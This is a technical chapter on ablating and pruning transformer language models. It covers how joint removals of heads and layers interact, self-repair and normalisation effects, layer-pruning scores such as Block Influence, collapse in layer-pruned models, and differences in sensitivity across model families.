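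## Moving from single removals to joint removals

Michel, Levy and Neubig's translation model could lose any one of 88 of its 96 encoder heads without a significant change in quality, but it could lose only about a fifth of its heads together. A profile of single removals doesn't predict such joint losses, because it leaves out how modules depend on each other. If $D$ is the damage that a removal causes, the interaction between modules $A$ and $B$ is the part of their joint damage that the single removals miss:

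$$I(A,B) = D(A \text{ and } B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

Three invented cases show that the interaction can have either sign. Damage here means the fall in the right answer's score.

| How the modules are related | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: A adds 2, and B adds 1.5 only if A is missing | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | +1.5 |
| Counterweight: A adds 2, and B always subtracts half of what A adds | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
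| Chain: B adds 2, but only if A supplies its input | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

When one module backs up another, single removals understate their combined effect. In a chain, adding up the losses from single removals counts the same loss twice. A positive interaction can occur whether B is a backup or a counterweight. Removing B alone distinguishes the two cases, because the score stays the same if B is a backup and rises if B is a counterweight.

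### Four heads that matter more together

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of a joint removal that causes more loss than the individual removals added together. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model on short stories, some of which contained an extra task. In those stories, a secret code appears in the text, and when prompted for it later, the model has to copy it from the earlier passage.

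To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how many independent directions each head's output spans at the question, over 2,000 examples. The output spans many directions if the head fetches a different codeword each time, and few if it always attends to the same position. In one training run, four of the 16 heads in layer 0 rose from about 2 directions to between 22 and 25 as the model learned the task. Xu then zeroed the outputs of these four heads in the trained model.

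| Heads removed from layer 0 | Accuracy on the codes | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads (matched control) | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 |

The joint drop is 0.692, nearly twice the 0.366 total of the four single drops. The matched control rules out the explanation that losing any four heads in this layer ruins the task. It is a good control because removing those heads raised the loss on ordinary stories by 0.10 nats, almost as much as the 0.12 from removing the four code heads.

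The gap between single and joint removals may arise because the four heads carry overlapping copies of the codeword, or because later layers compensate when only one head is removed. Self-repair among the four heads can't explain it, because heads in the same layer all read the same input, so removing one doesn't change what the others compute.

The gap could also arise solely from using accuracy as the measure. Suppose the right codeword leads its nearest rival by 3 points and each of the four heads adds 1 point to that lead. Removing one head leaves a 2-point lead, so the answer is still correct, while removing all four leaves a 1-point deficit. The losses in score add up, but accuracy doesn't change until the lead is gone. Measuring the codeword's score in each ablation would distinguish this threshold effect from real redundancy.

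Xu concludes that the full effect requires removing all four heads. Showing this would also require removing pairs and triples, because head 15 and one other head might account for most of the damage. Head 3's contribution is doubtful because removing it alone has the same effect as removing a random set of heads from the layer (0.831 in both cases). However, it attends to the codeword 42 times as strongly as to an ordinary position, so it probably takes part in the task.

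In a second training run of the same model, removing these four heads lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, and removing four heads in the last two layers lowered it to 0.273. The two drops add up to 0.528, slightly more than the intact model's accuracy, so removing both groups must lower accuracy by less than that sum. This is expected if the late heads depend on the early ones, as in the chain above.

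### How later modules respond to a loss

Researchers first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, when it was completing sentences with the correct one of two names. When they ablated the heads that normally copy the name, later heads copied it instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a larger model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared two measures of each layer's importance to the model's top answer.

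- The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's score. They calculated it by applying the unembedding to that output, with the final normalisation factor fixed at its intact value.
- The total effect is how much the score changes under resample ablation, with all later layers running as usual. They averaged over replacements from 15 other prompts.

One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because the ablation also deprives later layers of their input. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. To see why, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later modules:

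$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later modules}} \left(\text{DE}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{DE}_{\text{intact}}\right)$$

For attention sublayers in the middle of the model and somewhat later, the compensation rose almost linearly with the direct effect that the ablation removed. The best linear fit, at layer 23, explained 92% of the variance. The compensation was nearly always incomplete. In the middle layers, where it was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing an attention sublayer that directly added 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6.

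Two mechanisms contributed. In some cases, a later attention sublayer increased its own effect, hence the name Hydra. In the examples shown in detail, the increase came from a single attention sublayer, while the others hardly changed. In the other mechanism, late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less after the attention sublayer was ablated. Attention accounted for more of the response after early ablations, and the MLPs accounted for almost all of it at layer 23.

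These results also ruled out an earlier suggestion that models learn self-repair from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident and so reward robustness.

Their experiment removed whole sublayers and used one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens of the Pile and models from several families. They also used resample ablation, and defined self-repair as the part of the direct loss that does not reach the prediction:

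$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The amount varied a lot between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head raised the right token's score. An average of 70% repair can therefore include tokens with no repair and others with more than 100%.

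Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. The final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

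where $S$ and $S'$ are the numbers that the normalisation divides by before and after the ablation. Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S$ is 2% larger than $S'$. The remaining score gains 0.30 and the head's loss costs 0.51, so the net change is only −0.21. A 2% change in length has offset more than half of the loss.

The choice of replacement affects this rescaling. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, replacing its output with a value from another text shortened the residual stream vector on 91% of the head's most relevant tokens. Using a mean shortened it on 99% of them, and using zero shortened it on all of them. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's score even where that head had been contributing to it. Profiles based on zeroed weights can therefore include more of this rescaling effect than profiles based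 on resampling.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%, which sets negative values to zero and can raise the average. In some places they also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement, which seems right.

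Individual MLP neurons account for part of the remaining repair. In Llama 7B, where each MLP has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's lost direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. Such neurons often lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. The neurons that helped most varied from token to token. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Choosing the most helpful neuron separately for each token also inflates its apparent share, because some neuron will always change in the helpful direction by chance.

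Rushing and Nanda mention that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired, though they didn't test this systematically. If these heads aren't repaired, ranking heads by single ablation would place them above equally useful heads that have backups.

### Repair, opposition and passive damping

An error can also shrink relative to the stream without any later module compensating for it. Suppose an ablation leaves a gap of norm 2 in a stream of norm 10. If later layers lengthen the stream to 40 and write exactly what they would have written without the ablation, the gap still has norm 2 but falls from 20% of the stream to 5%. This is passive damping. In self-repair, a later module writes some of the missing vector again, so the gap itself might shrink from 2 to 0.5. The contraction ratio $\rho$ falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish passive damping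 from self-repair.

To separate passive damping from repair by later modules, an experimenter can run the ablated model with every later module's output fixed at its value in the intact model. This removes any repair and leaves the damping. Rushing and Nanda used a version of this test to isolate the effect of normalisation, which remains because it doesn't require any module to change its output. They count this effect as self-repair, but it has more in common with damping.

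Even when later modules change their output after an ablation, they may not be responding to damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of what looks like repair is opposition between heads that is already present in the intact model. On every text, one head acts as a counterweight, subtracting part of whatever another head adds. When the other head is ablated, the counterweight has less to subtract, so the net loss is smaller than the ablated head's direct effect. The paper identifies seven heads that follow this pattern in the task with two names. The late MLPs in Chinchilla also fit it, since they lower the leading answer's score even in the intact model. The attention sublayer that increases its effect after an ablation fits less well, unless its effect had also been reduced in proportion to the earlier sublayer's.

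Neighbouring layers often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, over about 100,000 tokens. Vectors from adjacent layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while those from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it.

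Patrawala and colleagues also report that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction when they change the output of the layer before it. This affects single-layer profiles because deleting a layer also removes the next layer's correction to it. If two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first, so deleting the first causes a net loss along its direction of 0.8 of its length rather than the full length. The effect is modest, and it can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 lacks this pattern of correction.

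Single ablations are poor at finding backup heads. GPT-2 small has eight known backups for the task with two names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 of the model's heads in two ways, first by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, then by how much that effect grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed. This growth is the interaction defined above, with the three main heads as $A$. The chance that a backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head rose from 0.60 in the first ranking to 0.94 in the second, where 0.50 is chance. The paper describes the backups as near the bottom of the first ranking, although 0.60 puts them slightly above the middle on average. Counterweights also have a positive interaction, so a high rank in the second ranking shows only that a head matters more when the main heads are missing. The paper therefore tests separately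 whether the heads it finds are responsible for the repair.

### Removing several layers

Deleting whole layers makes a model faster on ordinary hardware, which setting scattered weights to zero usually doesn't. It also tests whether a layer profile predicts the damage from removing several layers together. In 2024, two groups proposed removing the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least. Gromov and colleagues measured this change by the angle between the stream at different depths, then trained the pruned model further to recover its performance, as Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Structural Scalpel*. Gromov's paper, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, made deep layers the usual target. Because of the extra training, however, such results show how well a model can recover, not how much the original model depended on those layers.

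The other proposal was ShortGPT, by Men and colleagues, which scores each layer by its Block Influence:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1})\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream entering the layer and $h_{\ell+1}$ the stream leaving it. Tropeano and colleagues' score for attention sublayers has the same form. Basu and colleagues instead propose removing the layers with the smallest $|\rho - 1|$, those whose contraction ratio is closest to one, because a layer that neither shrinks nor magnifies relative errors probably does little.

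Neither score measures the effect of removing a layer, and each can miss a large change to the stream. A layer that rotated the stream by 90 degrees would have a very high Block Influence of 1, but its $\rho$ would be exactly one, because rotation changes neither the size of the error nor the size of the stream. A layer that only doubled the stream's length would have a Block Influence of zero, but its $\rho$ would be 0.25, far from one, if it left the error unchanged. The problem with $\rho$ also occurs in practice. Removing layer 1 of Llama 2 7B is catastrophic, yet its $\rho$ is 1.13, not far from the 1.04 of layer 12, the safest layer to remove.

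Basu and colleagues compared the two scores on Llama 2 7B, without retraining. They also report the best result for each number of layers, found through what they describe as an exhaustive search over all subsets of 31 layers. The intact model's perplexity is 5.47.

| Layers removed | Best subset | $\lvert\rho-1\rvert$ | Block Influence | Last layers first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.02 | 6.13 | 6.30 | 6.99 |
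| 4 | 7.01 | 7.92 | 8.45 | 9.96 |
| 6 | 8.75 | 10.67 | 15.47 | 15.47 |
| 8 | 11.61 | 14.62 | 23.75 | 25.41 |

There are 7.9 million subsets of eight layers. Testing them all at one second each would take about 91 days on one machine, so the tests must have been very short or spread over many machines. If the figures are right, removing eight layers chosen with $|\rho-1|$ gives a loss 0.23 nats above the lowest possible for eight layers, compared with 0.72 nats for Block Influence.

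The best subset also shows that the damage from removing layers isn't additive. Removing any one of 21 layers raises perplexity by less than 0.5. If these increases were additive, removing eight of those layers would raise perplexity by less than 4, but even the best eight raise it by 6.1. Some of that gap arises because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In nats, which are better suited to addition, the additive limit for eight layers is 0.70, and removing the best subset raises the loss by 0.75. The true excess is probably larger, because several of those layers fall well below the per-layer limit when removed alone. With four layers removed, the best subset stays within the additive limit, so the single-removal profile clearly fails to predict joint damage only when more layers are removed.

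Re-measuring after each removal accounts for some of the interactions. SLEB, an earlier method, removes one layer at a time and tests every remaining layer before choosing the next. To remove six of 32 layers, it needs 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 = 177 tests. Basu and colleagues quote a published perplexity of 9.14 for SLEB with about that many layers removed, close to the best subset's 8.75 and better than the 10.67 from $|\rho-1|$. The set-ups may differ in detail, but this suggests that updating a profile after each removal makes it much more useful.

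The two scores give completely different sets of layers, and which set is better depends on whether the measure is perplexity or accuracy. The next table comes from a separate run in which Basu and colleagues physically deleted the layers, so its perplexities differ slightly. Accuracy is an average over four sets of questions, on which the intact model scores 72.3%. The blend gives equal weight to both scores.

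| Criterion | Layers removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block Influence, 4 layers | 24, 26–28 | 8.77 | 68.2% |
| $\lvert\rho-1\rvert$, 4 layers | 10, 12, 13, 30 | 8.63 | 65.1% |
| Block Influence, 8 layers | 21, 23–29 | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| $\lvert\rho-1\rvert$, 8 layers | 7, 9–14, 30 | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| Blend, 8 layers | 10–14, 24, 26, 30 | 14.2 | 60.0% |

When eight layers are removed, choosing them by $|\rho-1|$ gives a loss 0.45 nats lower than choosing them by Block Influence, but slightly lower accuracy. Each set had only 300 questions, so each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference in accuracy could be noise. The safer conclusion is that much lower perplexity brought no gain in accuracy. This is possible because perplexity covers every token of ordinary text, while these tests only compare a few candidate answers.

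Which score works better also depends on the model. With four layers removed from Mistral 7B, Block Influence gives a perplexity of 8.2 and $|\rho-1|$ gives 9.0. One of three random choices beat $|\rho-1|$ with 8.7, although another reached 134.7. In Qwen3.5-2B, $|\rho-1|$ does better than Block Influence, at 33.4 against 46.2. Removing the last four layers was much worse than using either score, with perplexities of 62 in Mistral and 2,467 in Qwen. Lu and colleagues, however, cite an earlier comparison in which removing the last layers beat many scores that were more complicated. Models in such comparisons are often trained further after the removal, which might explain why the results differ.

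Lu and colleagues object that scores for individual layers ignore dependencies between layers and often select scattered ones, which they say disrupts the flow of information. Their method removes a single continuous block. It gives each layer a gate between 0 and 1, uses gradients to move the block to where the KL divergence from the intact model is lowest, and then retrains only the two layers on either side of the cut. With 25% of Llama 2 7B removed, the model kept 87% of its performance, between 0.6 and 11.7 points more than with rival methods. The comparison includes retraining, so the choice of layers may not explain the gain. Basu and colleagues' blend removes a scattered set, yet it had the lowest perplexity and the highest accuracy of their three choices. Restricting removal to a continuous block does make joint testing easier, because a 32-layer model has only 25 such blocks of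 eight layers and one could test them all.

### Why layer-pruned models collapse

Accuracy often falls slowly as layers are removed, then drops to near chance within a few more removals. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, studied this drop in Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. They repeatedly removed the layer with the lowest Block Influence, recalculating the scores after each removal. If a sequence of removals failed too soon, they started again from a better earlier state.

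At each layer they applied the final normalisation and used the logit lens to read off the scores of the answer options. The decision margin at layer $\ell$ is the average gap between the right option's score and that of the highest-scoring wrong one:

$$\text{DM}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\left[z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{best wrong}}\right]$$

In the intact models, the margin stays below zero through the early layers and then rises abruptly above it, at layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before the crossing the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. Early in the silent phase, the readout favours the same option for almost every question.

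They argue that a model can lose much of its decisive phase and still answer, because the crossing has already happened. When pruning reaches the silent phase, too few layers remain to bring about the crossing, so the margin stays negative to the end. Retraining supports the idea that depth is the limit, since it partly restored the crossing in Llama 3 8B with 12 layers removed, but not with 13 or 14.

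Pruning also affects the residual stream differently at the position where the model gives its answer than on average across tokens. With half of Llama 3 8B's layers removed, the stream at the last remaining layer, averaged over all tokens, was most similar to layer 24 of the intact model. At the answer position, it was most similar to layer 9. An average over tokens can therefore look normal even when the model has not formed its answer.

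The term "silent" is stronger than the margin justifies. If four options had random scores, the right one would still score about 0.85 standard deviations below the best of the other three on average, so a readout with no information should produce a negative margin. The early layers may also contain information about the answer in a form that the unembedding can't decode.

Shi and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the layer where the crossing occurs and the share of layers a model can lose. But all the points come from three models, two of which cross at almost the same depth, and a line through two clusters gives a strong correlation whatever the reason the clusters differ. They also prune by Block Influence, which selects late layers first, so the model has already lost many layers by the time the procedure reaches the silent phase. The experiment therefore can't separate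 the effect of which layers are removed from the effect of how many are removed.

Basu and colleagues' results on Llama 2 7B suggest that the number of layers removed matters more than which phase they come from. Seven of the eight layers selected using $|\rho-1|$ lie in that model's silent phase, while all eight selected using Block Influence lie in the decisive phase. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 58.3% with $|\rho-1|$ and 59.9% with Block Influence. Removing silent-phase layers is therefore not catastrophic in itself, at least when the later layers are intact.

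Shi and colleagues also removed single layers and adjacent pairs near the crossing in Llama 3 8B. The table below shows their accuracies, averaged separately for four-option and two-option questions.

| Layers removed | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| 17 | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| 18 | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| 19 | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| 16 and 17 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| 17 and 18 | 50.5% | 70.8% |
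| 18 and 19 | 62.9% | 71.5% |

Removing the pairs again does more damage than the single removals suggest. Removing layer 18 or layer 19 alone lowers the score only a little, but removing both lowers it to 62.9%. For the losses to be additive, the intact model would have to score 90%, 12 points more than the model scores without layer 19.

Removing layer 17 has a marked effect only on questions with four options. Removing layer 16, which is also in the silent phase, does little. A general failure to form decisions should also affect questions with two options, but these removals change little there. The layers around the crossing might instead help the model match an answer to one of several labels, which would connect this result with the narrow abilities that Nepal and colleagues found at similar depths. Testing the same questions with two, four and eight options would help to distinguish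 between these explanations.

### Sparsity schedules based on profiles

Engineers can also use a profile to decide how many weights to prune from each layer while keeping all the layers. OWL removes fewer weights from layers with more extreme activations. ATP increases sparsity by an equal step from each layer to the next. For 50% average sparsity, a search selected a step of 0.004, so a 32-layer model loses 43.8% of the weights in its first layer and 56.2% in its last. Basu and colleagues compared such schedules with uniform pruning, using Wanda to choose the weights within each layer.

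| Model and average sparsity | Intact | Uniform | OWL | ATP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, 50% | 13.5 | 26.0 | 31.6 | – |
| Mistral 7B, about 50% | 6.15 | 8.4 | 9.4 | – |
| Llama 2 7B, 50% | 5.47 | 6.94 | – | 6.88 |
| Llama 2 7B, 70% | 5.47 | 70.5 | – | 22.3 |

OWL does worse than uniform pruning in both tests. ATP makes almost no difference at 50% sparsity but lowers the loss by 1.15 nats at 70%. A schedule therefore seems to help mainly when pruning is severe enough for the early layers to start failing, so testing OWL only at 50% may underestimate it. Basu and colleagues' rules, which protect the early MLPs, reached 23.7 on Qwen3.5-2B and 8.8 on Mistral. They pruned slightly fewer weights than the uniform method in both cases, so the Qwen result is less impressive than it appears and the Mistral result is worse.

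Moving sparsity between the matrices of one layer failed in every test. The tests started from ATP on Llama 2 7B and shifted pruning from sensitive to less sensitive matrices, keeping each layer's total the same. A mild shift raised perplexity from 6.88 to 6.94 at 50% sparsity and from 22.3 to 29.1 at 70%. A shift twice as strong raised it to 7.20 and 63.0, respectively.

Basu and colleagues explain this by convexity, meaning that each further share of weights pruned does more damage than the last. Suppose pruning 40%, 50% or 60% of a matrix's weights does 1, 2 or 4 units of damage. Pruning two such matrices by 50% each does 4 units in total, while pruning one by 40% and the other by 60% does 5. But if one matrix is three times as sensitive, pruning it by 40% and the other by 60% lowers the total from 2 + 6 = 8 to 4 + 3 = 7. Convexity limits how far one should shift pruning from one matrix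 to another, but it doesn't make every shift harmful. If the scores correctly identified where pruning the next weight would do the least damage, a small enough shift would reduce the total.

So the scores themselves are probably part of the problem. In Llama 2 7B, pruning half of the MLP's gate matrix raises perplexity by 0.28, seven times the 0.04 increase from pruning half of the key matrix. But the gate has 2.7 times as many weights, so the difference per weight is only 2.6-fold. If the key matrix alone made up for lowering the gate's sparsity by 10 percentage points, its own sparsity would rise by 27 points, from 50% to 77%, where each further removal does more damage. Spreading the extra pruning over all four attention matrices would reduce that damage. The scores also come from pruning one type of matrix while the others are intact, and they can change once every matrix in the layer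 has lost half its weights.

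## Comparing families of dense transformers

Sensitivity profiles differ from model to model. V is the least sensitive attention matrix in GPT-2 under severe compression but the most sensitive in most larger models under rounding. The last layers are fragile in some models but not in others. Many of these differences could come from how the experimenters measured sensitivity rather than from the models' designs.

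### Measuring two models in the same way

Basu and colleagues pruned half the weights of Mistral 7B in two ways. Perplexity rose 11-fold (a 2.4-nat rise in loss) with their simplified score and 1.37-fold (0.31 nats) with the calibrated Wanda score, which uses sample texts. The two runs used different versions of the Wikipedia test text, but this explains little of the gap, because the intact model's perplexity was almost the same on both (6.31 and 6.15).

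The choice of score can reverse the order of two models. The table shows the factor by which perplexity increases when half the weights are removed. Qwen3.5-2B is a hybrid and appears only for this comparison.

| Model | Simplified score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 120 | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3 | 1.92 |

Mistral looks more fragile than Qwen3.5-2B under the simplified score and less fragile under the calibrated one. A fair comparison therefore requires using the same score for both models, removing the same share of weights, and testing on the same text. Preferably, the score should select the weights whose removal damages each model least.

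The intact models' perplexities also affect the comparison. Raising perplexity by 1 raises loss by 0.15 nats per token if the model starts at 6, but by only 0.04 if it starts at 26. Comparing the rise in loss avoids this problem, but loss per token still depends on how each model splits text into tokens. If pruning adds 300 nats of loss over a whole document, loss rises by 0.25 nats per token for a model that splits the document into 1,200 tokens, but by 0.20 for one that splits it into 1,500. Dividing the total by the number of characters makes the two comparable.

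### How much of layer 0 a model can lose

To compare the first layer's fragility across models, Basu and colleagues pruned only layer 0, at sparsities from 50% to 99%. They define a model's catastrophe threshold τ as the highest sparsity at which perplexity rises by less than 100. The table gives the results for their four dense models. The fourth column, calculated from the unpruned models' perplexities, gives the rise in loss equivalent to a perplexity rise of 100.

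| Model | Width of the stream | Intact perplexity | Rise in loss allowed (nats) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 26.5 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 19.9 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 0.95 |

Mistral can lose 95% of the weights in its first layer before its perplexity rises by 100, the limit for catastrophic damage, whereas GPT-2 small has already passed that limit at 70%. The limit favours Mistral because a model that starts with low perplexity can take more damage before reaching it. A fixed rise of 1.5 nats in loss would be a fairer limit and would probably bring the two thresholds closer together, but it is unlikely to close a gap this wide.

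The experiment also used the simplified score, so τ partly reflects how well that score suits each model's first layer. For the two GPT-2 models, 0.50 was the lowest sparsity tested, so the results can't show whether one is more fragile than the other.

### The collapse of Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B had by far the worst result when Basu and colleagues pruned half the weights in every layer. Its perplexity rose 42,922-fold to about 450,000, three times the perplexity of guessing uniformly among its roughly 150,000 tokens. Mistral 7B, which has the same width, degraded far less under the same pruning.

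Layer 0 alone can't be responsible, because Qwen3-8B tolerates 80% sparsity there when the other layers are intact. Either another layer fails at 50%, or the errors of many layers combine. Pruning the layers one at a time would distinguish these possibilities. In Mistral, the worst single layer at 50% sparsity raised perplexity by only 0.07. If all 32 layers were that sensitive and the increases in loss added up, the total would be 0.35 nats, close to the 0.31 measured with the calibrated score and far below the 2.4 measured with the simplified one.

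Basu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the combination of tied embeddings, a high share of layers that amplify errors, and a largest contraction ratio of 1.33. They acknowledge that this explanation is based on correlation.

A model with tied embeddings uses one matrix as both its embedding table and its unembedding. Qwen3-8B's released configuration has this option switched off, and its parameter count confirms that it uses two matrices. Qwen lists 8.2 billion parameters in total and 6.95 billion without the embeddings, and the difference of 1.25 billion matches two tables of 151,936 tokens by 4,096 numbers. The smaller Qwen3 models do tie their embeddings, which may be the source of the mistaken claim that Qwen3-8B does. GPT-2 also ties its embeddings, and its perplexity rose only 120-fold after ablation.

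Qwen3-8B differs little from the other models in the other two properties. It amplifies errors at 49% of its layer transitions, compared with 45% in Mistral. Its largest ratio, 1.33, is within the range of 1.1 to 1.7 that Basu and colleagues saw between repeated measurements. GPT-2 Medium's largest ratio is 2.05, yet it lost about as much as GPT-2 Small, whose ratio never exceeds 0.96.

A more likely cause is the simplified score, which ignores how large each weight's input is. If a few inputs in Qwen3-8B are extremely large, pruning by this score could remove small weights that carry much of the signal. The published comparison with calibrated scores doesn't include Qwen3-8B, so the obvious next test is to prune that model using calibrated scores. If perplexity then rose only two- or threefold, that would suggest the simplified score caused the collapse.

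Basu and colleagues also combine contraction and width in a compression fragility index:

$$\text{CFI} = f_{\text{amp}} \cdot L \cdot \max(0, \ln \rho_{\max}) + \frac{C}{d}$$

Here $f_{\text{amp}}$ is the share of transitions that amplify errors, $L$ is the number of layers, $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest contraction ratio, $d$ is the width, and $C$ is a constant of about 2,000 fitted to the data. The index ranks the six models correctly by damage, except that it reverses the two hybrids. But a good match is easy to get with six data points, a fitted constant and a choice of formula. The index is also unstable. Mistral scores 2.4 with its measured ratio of 1.14, but it would score 8.2 with a ratio of 1.7, the top of the range between runs. That would make it the most fragile of the six, above Qwen3-8B at 5.5. The paper describes the index as an observation, not a validated predictor.

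### First layers and middle layers

Some experiments disturb attention without touching any weights. Lee, Delacour and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Sparse Attention for Memory-Bound Inference*, developed a method that reads only a random sample of value vectors. A head draws $S$ tokens, with probabilities equal to its attention weights, and averages their values. The result is correct on average, but it is noisy. If $o$ is the exact output and $\hat{o}$ the sampled one, the expected squared error is

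$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{o} - o\|^2 = \frac{1}{S}\left(\sum_j a_j \|v_j\|^2 - \Big\|\sum_j a_j v_j\Big\|^2\right)$$

where $a_j$ and $v_j$ are the attention weight and value of token $j$. To find out which layers need precise attention, Lee and colleagues set $S$ to 1 in one layer at a time, so that every head there copies a single randomly drawn token. A head that puts all its attention on one token is unaffected. The working head from the earlier example, which normally outputs 7.11, would output 10 about 71% of the time and 0 otherwise.

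In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the first layer this way made accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions collapse, while ablating other layers did much less harm. In a model the paper calls DeepSeek 7B, the sensitive layers were layers 12 to 18 of 28.

Despite its name, the second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is a Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1, so the comparison is between Llama and Qwen designs with different later training. The conditions also differed. The remaining layers drew 256 samples in Llama but 16 in the Qwen model, which had already lowered the latter's accuracy on mathematics from 89% to 79%. Lee and colleagues report similar patterns with other budgets. But the Qwen model's prompts and answers together were also about five times as long as Llama's on these problems, so small errors had more chances to ruin an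 answer.

A further experiment weakens this contrast. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the best way to divide 224 samples among the Qwen model's 28 layers. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 52% with eight samples per layer to 66% with the learned division. The learned division gave more samples to the middle layers, as expected, but also to the first layer, which had seemed tolerant in the single-layer test. Perhaps both models need precise attention in their first layer, and the Qwen model also needs it in its middle layers.

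Neither result carries over to deleting whole layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has the same architecture, Nepal and colleagues found that layer 23 was critical for mathematics. Random sampling does the most damage where heads combine many different values, while deletion removes everything the layer adds, including the MLP's output.

### The first layer of Gemma 7B

The first layer also stands out in Gemma 7B. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, asked how many tokens an attention head needs. They kept the $N$ tokens with the highest attention weights, set the other weights to zero and left the kept weights unchanged. When they kept 128 tokens in layer 0 of Gemma 7B, with every other layer intact, the loss rose by 70.9%. Doing this to head 12 alone raised the loss by 62.1% in a smaller sample of documents.

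No layer in the other two models scanned came close to Gemma's first layer. Treating the worst layer raised the loss by 1.9% in Qwen, with 16 tokens kept, and by 0.3% in Mistral, with 8 kept. The settings differ, but Gemma kept many more tokens, which should have helped it, and its loss still rose far more. It therefore seems safe to conclude that its first layer is unusually sensitive to this treatment.

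It is less clear what the layer needs. Mudarisov and colleagues applied the same limit to every layer at once and looked for the smallest $N$ that kept the rise in loss below 5%. They then repeated the search after rescaling the kept attention weights to sum to one again.

| Model | Tokens needed, weights unchanged | Tokens needed, weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 226 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 15 |
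| Mistral 7B | 14 | 8 |

With rescaling, Gemma goes from needing by far the most tokens to needing the fewest. So its heads don't depend on the content of 226 separate tokens. Dropping tokens without rescaling shrinks a head's output, which seems to cause most of the harm. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens with similar values, keeping 128 of them reduces its output to 12.8% of its normal size, even though averaging those 128 values would give almost exactly the right output.

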